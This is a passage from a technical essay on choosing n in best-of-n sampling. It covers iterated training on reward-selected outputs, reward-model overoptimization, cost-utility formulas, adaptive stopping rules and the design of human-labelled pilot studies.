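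The same conclusion holds in theory without assuming normal distributions. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a model that retrains repeatedly on the outputs people prefer. They prove that, when rewards are exponentiated, the gain in each round is at least proportional to the variance of the reward among current outputs, and that this variance eventually shrinks to zero. Their proof treats the reward used for selection as the goal. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), when that reward differs from what users want, the true reward still rises in any round where the two have a positive covariance among the current model's outputs. Those outputs change with retraining, so a reward model that meets this condition in one round may not meet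 it in a later one.

### Experiments over several rounds

A direct test of the calculation would keep one reward model fixed and measure its within-prompt validity after each round, but the closest experiments measure something slightly different.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) trained language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own answers to GSM8K problems, using only the answers each model approved. In each round, it measured the gain from selection by comparing the accuracy of the approved answers with that of all answers. The gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size.

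That is much faster than in the table, where the third round still brings half the gain of the first. Part of the difference may be that the judge in the main runs gave only a yes or a no. If training produced only answers that get a yes, every answer would get the same score, and a second round would gain nothing. But the judge was the same model as the writer, so it also changed in every round, and it is unclear whether the gain shrank because the scores became more alike or because the judge got worse. In another comparison in the paper, which used the same judge for different writers, the gain from selection was smaller for stronger writers, whose mistakes are harder to detect.

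True quality has also fallen slightly. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on selections from 16 answers per problem reached 21.5% accuracy after the first round but fell to 20.7% by the fourth. The paper attributes this to correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning, which are more likely to turn up when n is larger.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides a counterexample. A small language model trained for 100 steps on mathematics problems, using a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was right. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Throughout training, the judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, so the model didn't learn to exploit the judge's errors. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose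 from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same result as training with the known correct answers.

This is good evidence that overoptimization isn't inevitable when a model trains against a strong judge. It is weaker evidence about validity, because a steady average doesn't show whether the judge still ranked answers to the same problem as well as before. On 57% of the problems, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so no judge could have helped choose among them.

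Developers can restore some of the reward model's validity by retraining it on the new model's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning with a large gold model in place of human judges. Before each round, they collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model. The difference between its scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round, with the improvement levelling off after about three. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest.

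Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, early overoptimization was hard to undo, and average gold scores stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The experiments used very small reward models and reinforcement learning, so the numbers may not carry over to rejection sampling, but a developer can restart from the original model just as easily there.

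*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model with comparisons between responses from before and after each round of training. Used alone, these comparisons made the reward model slightly worse, so they seem to work better as a supplement to ordinary preference data. Whatever the source of new labels, the developer should measure validity again on the current model's responses because, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading.

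### Lost data and lost variety

Stricter selection leaves fewer examples to train on. With a budget of 64,000 responses and the same reward model as in the table, best-of-8 produces 8,000 training examples that average 5.7 points above the model's ordinary output, while best-of-64 produces 1,000 that average 9.4 points above. Keeping the top 8 of 64 responses for each of 1,000 prompts also produces 8,000 examples, with an average gain of about 6.5 points, but they cover an eighth as many prompts as best-of-8.

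Keeping every response that passes a check causes a different imbalance. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems and kept the correct ones. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples kept, and five problems supplied none. Training on these examples raised accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO on the same problems reached 78.8%. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, and most of its advantage was on hard problems.

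On a subset of 73 problems, accuracy was 70.1% when the samples were spread over three rounds and 66.9% when the same number were drawn all at once. The later models solved more problems, so the developer could keep 7,828 correct answers instead of 6,653. An exact check was available, which avoids the danger of exploiting a flawed judge. The 3.2-point advantage is only slightly larger than the variation of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when evaluating the same model on different machines.

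Repeated selection makes a model's responses more alike. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that variety in wording, meaning and reasoning fell over successive rounds, among both right and wrong answers. In *Mind the Gap*, later models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, because training had made common right answers more common and removed some rare ones. A user who runs best-of-n sampling with a large n on the finished model therefore loses some of the rare right answers that a large n is meant to find.

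Mixing in original data at every round limits the damage. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution, while its expected reward stays above its starting level. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between reward models with conflicting preferences, so that no single one repeatedly narrows the output.

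### Preference pairs from the best of n

The losing responses can also be useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pairing them with better responses to make preference data, which can train a new reward model or train a language model directly.

For this purpose, a larger n isn't always better, even with a perfect judge. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study pairs that match the best of n responses with a random loser or with the worst. They show that a larger n has two opposing effects:

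- The difference in score that the reward model should learn between any two responses grows roughly in proportion to n, so errors in training are less likely to reverse their order.
- The pairs cover fewer kinds of comparison. With n = 2, a quarter of pairs consist of two responses from the worse half of the model's output. With n = 8, only one pair in 256 does.

The first effect matters more when there are few pairs, and the second when there are many. In an experiment with artificial data, a larger n gave higher accuracy with small training sets, but n = 2 was at least as good with 8,192 pairs or more. In a test with real prompts and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2. In that test, n = 2 eventually matched larger values of n but never did better.

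Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when they are plentiful. This advice depends on how much work a label takes, and they count one label per pair. A knockout tournament needs n − 1 comparisons to find the best of n responses, not about log₂ n as they say; log₂ n is the number of rounds. If an annotator compares two responses at a time, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 take 30,720 comparisons, while 8,192 pairs with n = 2 take 8,192 and need half as many generated responses. A large n saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 almost at a glance, which is plausible for images but not for long answers.

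The choice of loser also matters if the reward model will later be used in best-of-n sampling, because it will have to distinguish between very good responses. With n = 2, both responses are from the top tenth of the language model's output in 1% of pairs. Pairing the best of 16 with a random loser raises this to 5%, while pairing it with the worst of 16 almost never gives two responses from the top tenth.

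In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) focus labeling on pairs of responses that are nearly tied, because the order of a very good and a very bad response is usually clear already. A developer with a limited number of human labels could therefore use them for prompts where the top two candidates have close scores, because those comparisons determine which response is selected.

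## Choosing n from costs and a pilot study

A developer who knows a reward model's validity can predict the gain from any n, but still has to decide when one more response would cost more than it adds. Industrial psychologists have a formula for this, but its answer is only as accurate as the predicted gains it uses. A pilot study can check those predictions on real prompts.

### The utility model

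The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser model subtracts the cost of testing from the value of hiring better people. As Cabrera and Raju set it out, the gain over hiring at random is

gain = hires × SD_y × ρ × (average standardized score of those hired) − applicants × cost per applicant

where SD_y is the standard deviation of job performance in money. Best-of-n sampling makes one hire per prompt from n applicants, so the formula becomes

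net value per prompt = A × ρ × e_n − c × n

Here A is the value of one standard deviation of quality, and c is the cost of generating and scoring one response.

Suppose an assistant's users earn $48 an hour, and an answer one standard deviation better saves them 15 seconds, worth $0.20. If a response costs $0.002 to generate and score, an improvement of one standard deviation is worth the cost of 100 responses.

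With a validity of 0.5, each unit of e_n is then worth 50 responses. The 22nd response raises e_n by 0.0205, which is worth slightly more than one response, and the 23rd raises it by 0.0195, which is worth slightly less, so the best n is 22. The net value is 50 × 1.91 − 22, or about 73 responses. With a validity of 0.25, the best n is 12 and the net value is about 29.

| Value of one standard deviation, in responses | Best n, ρ = 0.25 | Best n, ρ = 0.5 |
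|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 12 | 22 |
| 1,000 | about 90 | about 170 |
| 10,000 | about 740 | about 1,400 |

When the best n is between about 10 and 200, it is a third to a half of ρA/c. A second response is worth generating only if ρA is at least 1.8 times c.

A better reward model justifies a larger n, because each extra response adds more. It also greatly increases the net value of selection. In the example, generating and scoring each response could cost almost six times as much with the reward model of validity 0.5 as with the one of validity 0.25, and the net value would still be the same.

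If answers are either right or wrong, the method uses the value of a right answer times the success rate from the Taylor-Russell model instead of A × ρ × e_n. The rest of the method is the same.

### Pricing a standard deviation

In hiring, SD_y has always been the hardest quantity to estimate. The best-known method asks supervisors how much an employee at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles is worth per year, since those points are about one standard deviation apart. Cabrera and Raju note that supervisors often give very different figures for the same percentile. A simpler rule sets SD_y at 40% of average salary. According to personnelSelectionUtility, the percentile method tends to give values about 1.8 times as large as the 40% rule, and reasonable methods can differ by a factor of two or more.

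An error of that size doubles the estimated value of a hiring test, but it does much less harm when the aim is to choose n. Suppose one standard deviation is really worth 100 responses and the validity is 0.5. A developer who thinks it is worth 200 will choose n = 40 and lose 7% of the best possible net value. One who thinks it is worth 50 will choose n = 12 and lose about 5%. Net value changes little with n near its maximum, so a rough estimate of what a standard deviation is worth is good enough for choosing n, though not for reporting how much money selection makes.

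A developer can also run the calculation in reverse, to find how much a better answer must be worth for a given n to be the best choice. Hiring researchers call this break-even analysis. With a validity of 0.5, n = 8 is best if an improvement of one standard deviation is worth about 30 responses, and n = 64 is best if it is worth about 340. A developer may find it easier to judge whether a better answer is worth 30 responses or 340 than to estimate its value from scratch.

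### Compared with what?

The other main criticism is that the standard model compares a new test with hiring at random, which almost no employer does. Sturman and Judge (1995), in *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes*, cite figures that 97% of organizations check references and 81% interview. They recalculated earlier studies assuming the employer would keep its interview and add the new test, and found that the usual method had overstated the value of adding the test by 84% on average.

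personnelSelectionUtility gives an example in which a test with validity 0.35 has a net value of $7.3 million compared with random hiring. If the firm already uses a procedure with validity 0.20, the figure is $3.1 million. That is a fall of 58%, although the guide's text puts it at about 40%.

Random choice is the right baseline for a service that currently returns the first response it generates, but for one that already uses best-of-4, the baseline is best-of-4. In the example with a validity of 0.5, best-of-4 already has a net value of about 47 responses over random choice, so moving to best-of-22 adds only 26, not the full 73 that best-of-22 gains over random choice.

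Another way to spend the money is on a larger language model. Suppose one costs ten times as much per response, and its responses are one standard deviation better on average. A single response from it has a net value of 100 − 10 = 90, which is higher than the net value of best-of-22 from the smaller model. We can also use best-of-n sampling with the larger model, but at ten times the cost per response the best n is only 3, if validity and spread stay the same.

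### Stopping when the score is good enough

With a fixed n, a service generates as many responses to a prompt where the second is excellent as to one where the first twenty are poor. If it generates them one at a time, it can stop early. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this kind of problem in the 1970s under the name Pandora's Box. A player pays to open each box, which contains a random prize, and may keep only the best prize found. When all boxes are alike and the distribution of prizes is known, the best policy is to stop at the first prize above a fixed threshold. At that threshold, the expected improvement from opening one more box equals the cost of opening it.

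In the running example, with normal scores and a validity of 0.5, the threshold is 1.66 standard deviations above average. About one response in 21 scores higher, so the service generates 21 on average, nearly the same as with best-of-22. But the net value rises from 73 to 83 because the service stops generating once it has a good response. It could instead match the average score of best-of-22 with about 14 responses on average.

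In a real service, the distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown, so Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it as the responses arrive. They exponentiate the scores and fit a curve to the upper half, then use a deliberately high estimate of the stopping threshold so that early luck is less likely to end the search too soon. Because score levels vary between prompts, they convert each score to an "acceptance rate". A response at or above the estimated 99th percentile for its prompt has a rate of 100%, and a response that scores one point below that percentile has a rate of 54%.

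They tested the rule on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, using 960 stored responses for each combination. For target acceptance rates of 75% or more, the rule needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than a fixed n with the same average acceptance rate. At equal average cost, the response it chose scored higher than the one chosen with a fixed n more than 54% of the time in most settings, counting each tie as half a win.

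Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, use a Bayesian version that assumes normal scores with unknown mean and spread. It starts with three responses and then continues only while the expected improvement in score is worth the cost. They also measured accuracy on mathematics problems, with these results for a limit of 32 responses and a 70-billion-parameter reward model:

| Language model | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average responses, BEACON |
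|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The rule lowers accuracy by about one percentage point and avoids generating between half and five sixths of the responses. This is good evidence that best-of-32 was wasteful on these problems, at least with a reward model this strong.

### When waiting also costs something

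Generating responses one at a time is slow. Wan and colleagues found that batches of eight were 2.85 times as fast as single draws, but raised the average number of responses from 15.8 to 19.4. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) allows at most two batches and penalizes time spent waiting. After the first batch, its rule compares the expected improvement from a second with the added penalty. A slow first batch makes a second less likely, because the server is probably busy and the second would be slow too.

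They measure a response by its rank u, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that score lower. If the best response so far has rank u, a second batch of N responses improves the rank by an expected

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With N = 20, this is 0.019 if the first batch reached the 95th percentile, and 0.001 if it reached the 99th. The service has to estimate u from the first batch, and errors in that estimate reduce the savings. When waiting adds nothing to the cost, the rule reaches the same average rank as best-of-40 at 10.1% less cost, compared with 25% less if it knew u exactly.

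The savings depend heavily on how the server's latency changes with batch size. When delay is heavily penalized and latency grows in proportion to batch size, the rule saves 28.2%. When latency doesn't depend on batch size, the rule saves almost nothing, because a large first batch takes no longer than a small one. Jacobson and colleagues used real reward scores but simulated the latencies, so the savings on an actual server could differ.

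### The score is still the goal

All three rules aim to maximize the reward model's score or its rank. A developer can use them to reach a given score with less compute, but not to determine whether that score is worth reaching. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a systematically miscalibrated reward model could make their rule stop at the wrong time.

Part of the problem is that the rules don't separate variation in quality from the reward model's own noise. BEACON generates more responses when scores vary widely. That is the right decision if the answers to a prompt differ in quality, but if they are equally good and the scores vary only because of noise, it wastes the most computation on the prompts where selection helps least. A rule based on ranks has a similar defect, because it assigns the same value to a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile on every prompt, even where all responses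 are equally good.

Stopping early doesn't remove the danger of overoptimization either. The chosen response is a random one from those scoring above the threshold, so cheaper samples and a higher threshold have the same effect as a larger n. For the "bending" reward model described earlier, the accepted responses are worse than average once the threshold exceeds 2.67 standard deviations.

An adaptive rule therefore needs upper limits on the threshold and the number of responses, and setting them requires quality labels. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule uses scores alone to detect a turning point, but they leave detecting it accurately from real data at a finite n to future work.

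### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses quality labels to find the n at which true quality peaks. It converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 and lets q(u) be the average quality of responses at that percentile. Expected quality is then the average of q(u) under the winner's density, nuⁿ⁻¹. At a peak, a small change in n makes no difference, which means that

∫ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, over u from 0 to 1

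The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 20, this is the 95th percentile. If the responses above it are sufficiently better than those below, the integral is positive and n should rise. HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over labelled responses, searches for the n that makes the sum zero, and rounds to a whole number.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best responses are around the 92nd percentile. The equation gives n = 12.5, and direct calculation shows that n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good.

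The search relies on their theorem that the curve turns at most once, which is too strong. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Suppose q(u) = u(1 − u) + 2,000u¹⁰⁰⁰(1 − u), which has a low hump in the middle and a high one near the top. Expected quality then peaks at n = 2, falls by half by about n = 20, and reaches a much higher peak near n = 1,000. The integral is also zero at the low point, so the search could return the worst n in the range. Plotting the whole curve guards against this.

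In the first of two kinds of experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, then reversed the order of the scores among the top responses. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned strength beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50.

The second used small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True quality often rose and then fell, particularly when the training labels were noisy or few. Choosing n well was enough for ordinary best-of-n to reach the same peak as the soft rule. In some runs quality fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In others it was flat or falling at first and improved only at large n.

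The soft rule helped mainly by keeping quality close to the peak when n was too large. A later test, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), found less benefit in models that control robots. With 75 candidates per decision, no single strength of soft selection was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. A developer who cares about two outcomes has to decide how to weigh them before tuning.

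HedgeTune could use about ten million labelled responses in the second experiment because a reward model supplied the labels. Human labels are far scarcer, so it is better to choose which responses to label than to pick them at random. At n = 100, about 95% of winners come from the top 3% of scores, so about 970 of 1,000 random labels would go to responses that rarely win.

### A pilot study

The following procedure needs few labels per prompt and makes no assumption about the shape of the curve.

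1. Draw a random sample of prompts from real use. Benchmark prompts may have a different spread of quality and a different validity.
2. Generate a large batch for each prompt, say 256 responses, with the language model and settings that the service will use. Score them all in the format the service will use.
3. Keep the responses in the order the model produced them, and find the highest scorer among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.
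4. Add one or two losers chosen at random from the whole batch.
5. Have people grade these responses without seeing the scores or knowing which response won. The same person should grade all the responses to a prompt, so that a strict or lenient grader affects them equally.
6. Plot average quality against n, with a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of neighbouring points.
7. Subtract the cost of n responses and choose the best n that is below any sign of a peak.

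The first response in each batch is a random one, so it gives the quality at n = 1. The same response often wins at more than one value of n, and then it needs only one label. For example, the winner among the first 64 responses is also the winner among all 256 a quarter of the time. The five values of n therefore require four labels per prompt on average. Labels on the random losers show how much quality varies within a prompt and, together with the first response's label, give an estimate of validity.

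The labels must come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues also call for independent ground truth when measuring accuracy among top-scoring responses, which they present as an audit to run before deployment. For code, the source could be a much more extensive set of tests than the one used in selection.

The developer should calculate the intervals by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent. A developer with enough labels to cover every response in the batch can use the subset-averaging formula described earlier, which gives a less noisy curve.

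Step 7 is deliberately cautious. If quality is highest at n = 64 and slightly lower at n = 256, the developer should stay at 64 or below, even though the drop may be due to chance. When responses cost something, choosing a smaller n loses little net value. In the example where the best n is 22, choosing 16 loses less than 2%. The loss is larger when responses are nearly free, so a larger pilot may then be worthwhile. In either case, n shouldn't exceed the largest value in the pilot.

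### How many labels

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the standard sample-size formula:

number of prompts = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × s² / Δ²

Δ is the smallest change worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the measured difference across prompts. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85.

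Suppose the developer wants to detect a change of 0.1σ between n = 16 and n = 64. If the two winners come from separate batches and each varies in quality about as much as an ordinary response, s² is 2σ², and the pilot needs about 1,570 prompts and 3,140 labels. With the nested batches described above, the two winners are the same response on a quarter of prompts, so the difference on those prompts is zero. This lowers s² to 1.5σ², and the pilot needs only about 1,180 prompts and 2,060 labels.

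Both figures rely on comparing responses to the same prompt. Pairing also helps when answers are scored as right or wrong, because only prompts where the two winners differ in correctness affect the result. Across 40 comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paired test was a median of 2.15 times as efficient as the usual unpaired formula.

If grader error accounts for half the variance in labels within a prompt, the pilot needs twice as many prompts, about 2,360, and about 4,120 labels. Having two people grade each response would reduce the number of prompts to about 1,770 but require about 6,200 gradings, so adding prompts is better than adding graders unless prompts are hard to obtain.

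If the number of prompts is fixed, the formula gives the smallest change the pilot can reliably detect. With 300 prompts, this change is about 0.2σ between n = 16 and n = 64. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the formula this way to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

A harmful decline can be much easier to detect than a change of 0.1σ. With the bending reward model, detecting the slight fall in the gain between n = 8 and n = 32 would take about 3,300 prompts, but detecting the much larger fall between n = 8 and n = 256 would take only about 170. Starting with about 200 prompts and widely spaced values of n therefore makes sense. The developer can add prompts later if the choice between two neighbouring values matters.

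A small improvement is often not worth the cost of detecting it. At $1 per label, 2,060 labels cost $2,060. If one standard deviation is worth $0.20, an improvement of 0.1σ gains $0.02 per prompt, so recovering the cost of the labels takes about 100,000 prompts. A small service can reasonably settle for a few hundred labels and a modest n.

A language model could supply the labels for much less money. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* calculates that increasing a sample from 100 to 1,000 raises the chance of detecting a small effect from 52% to over 99.9%. But a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the labelling model's ratings, and that model, like a gold model, may share the reward model's errors. At a minimum, people should grade the winners at the chosen n and at the largest n, along with a random response to each of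 the same prompts.

### After the pilot

Once the service is running, the developer can watch several things without any labels:

- the spread of scores within each prompt, and how often the top score is tied
- how far the winner scores above its prompt's average, in standard deviations
- the length of the winners compared with the losers, and the frequency of any known flaw among them
- how often a second reward model would rank the winner in the lower half of the batch

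A change in any of these shows that the pool of responses or the scores have changed, but labels are needed to tell whether quality has fallen. Grading one winner and one random loser for each of 50 prompts a week gives an average difference with a standard error of about 0.2σ, ignoring labelling errors. In the example with n = 22 and a validity of 0.5, the expected difference is 1.0σ. If the gain halved, the drop would usually be detectable within two or three weeks, but a small decline would take months to detect. Ratings of winners alone are a poor substitute because of range restriction.

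The developer should repeat the pilot after any change to the language model, the reward model, the sampling temperature or the format in which the reward model receives responses. The developer should also repeat it when there is a new kind of user or task, or when the weekly difference halves and stays that low for several weeks. Training the language model on responses that the same reward model selected is another reason to repeat it, because the old limit on n no longer applies.

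If the price of computation changes, the developer doesn't need new labels. The curve of quality against n stays the same, so the developer can subtract the new cost from it to find the new best n, up to the largest n in the pilot.
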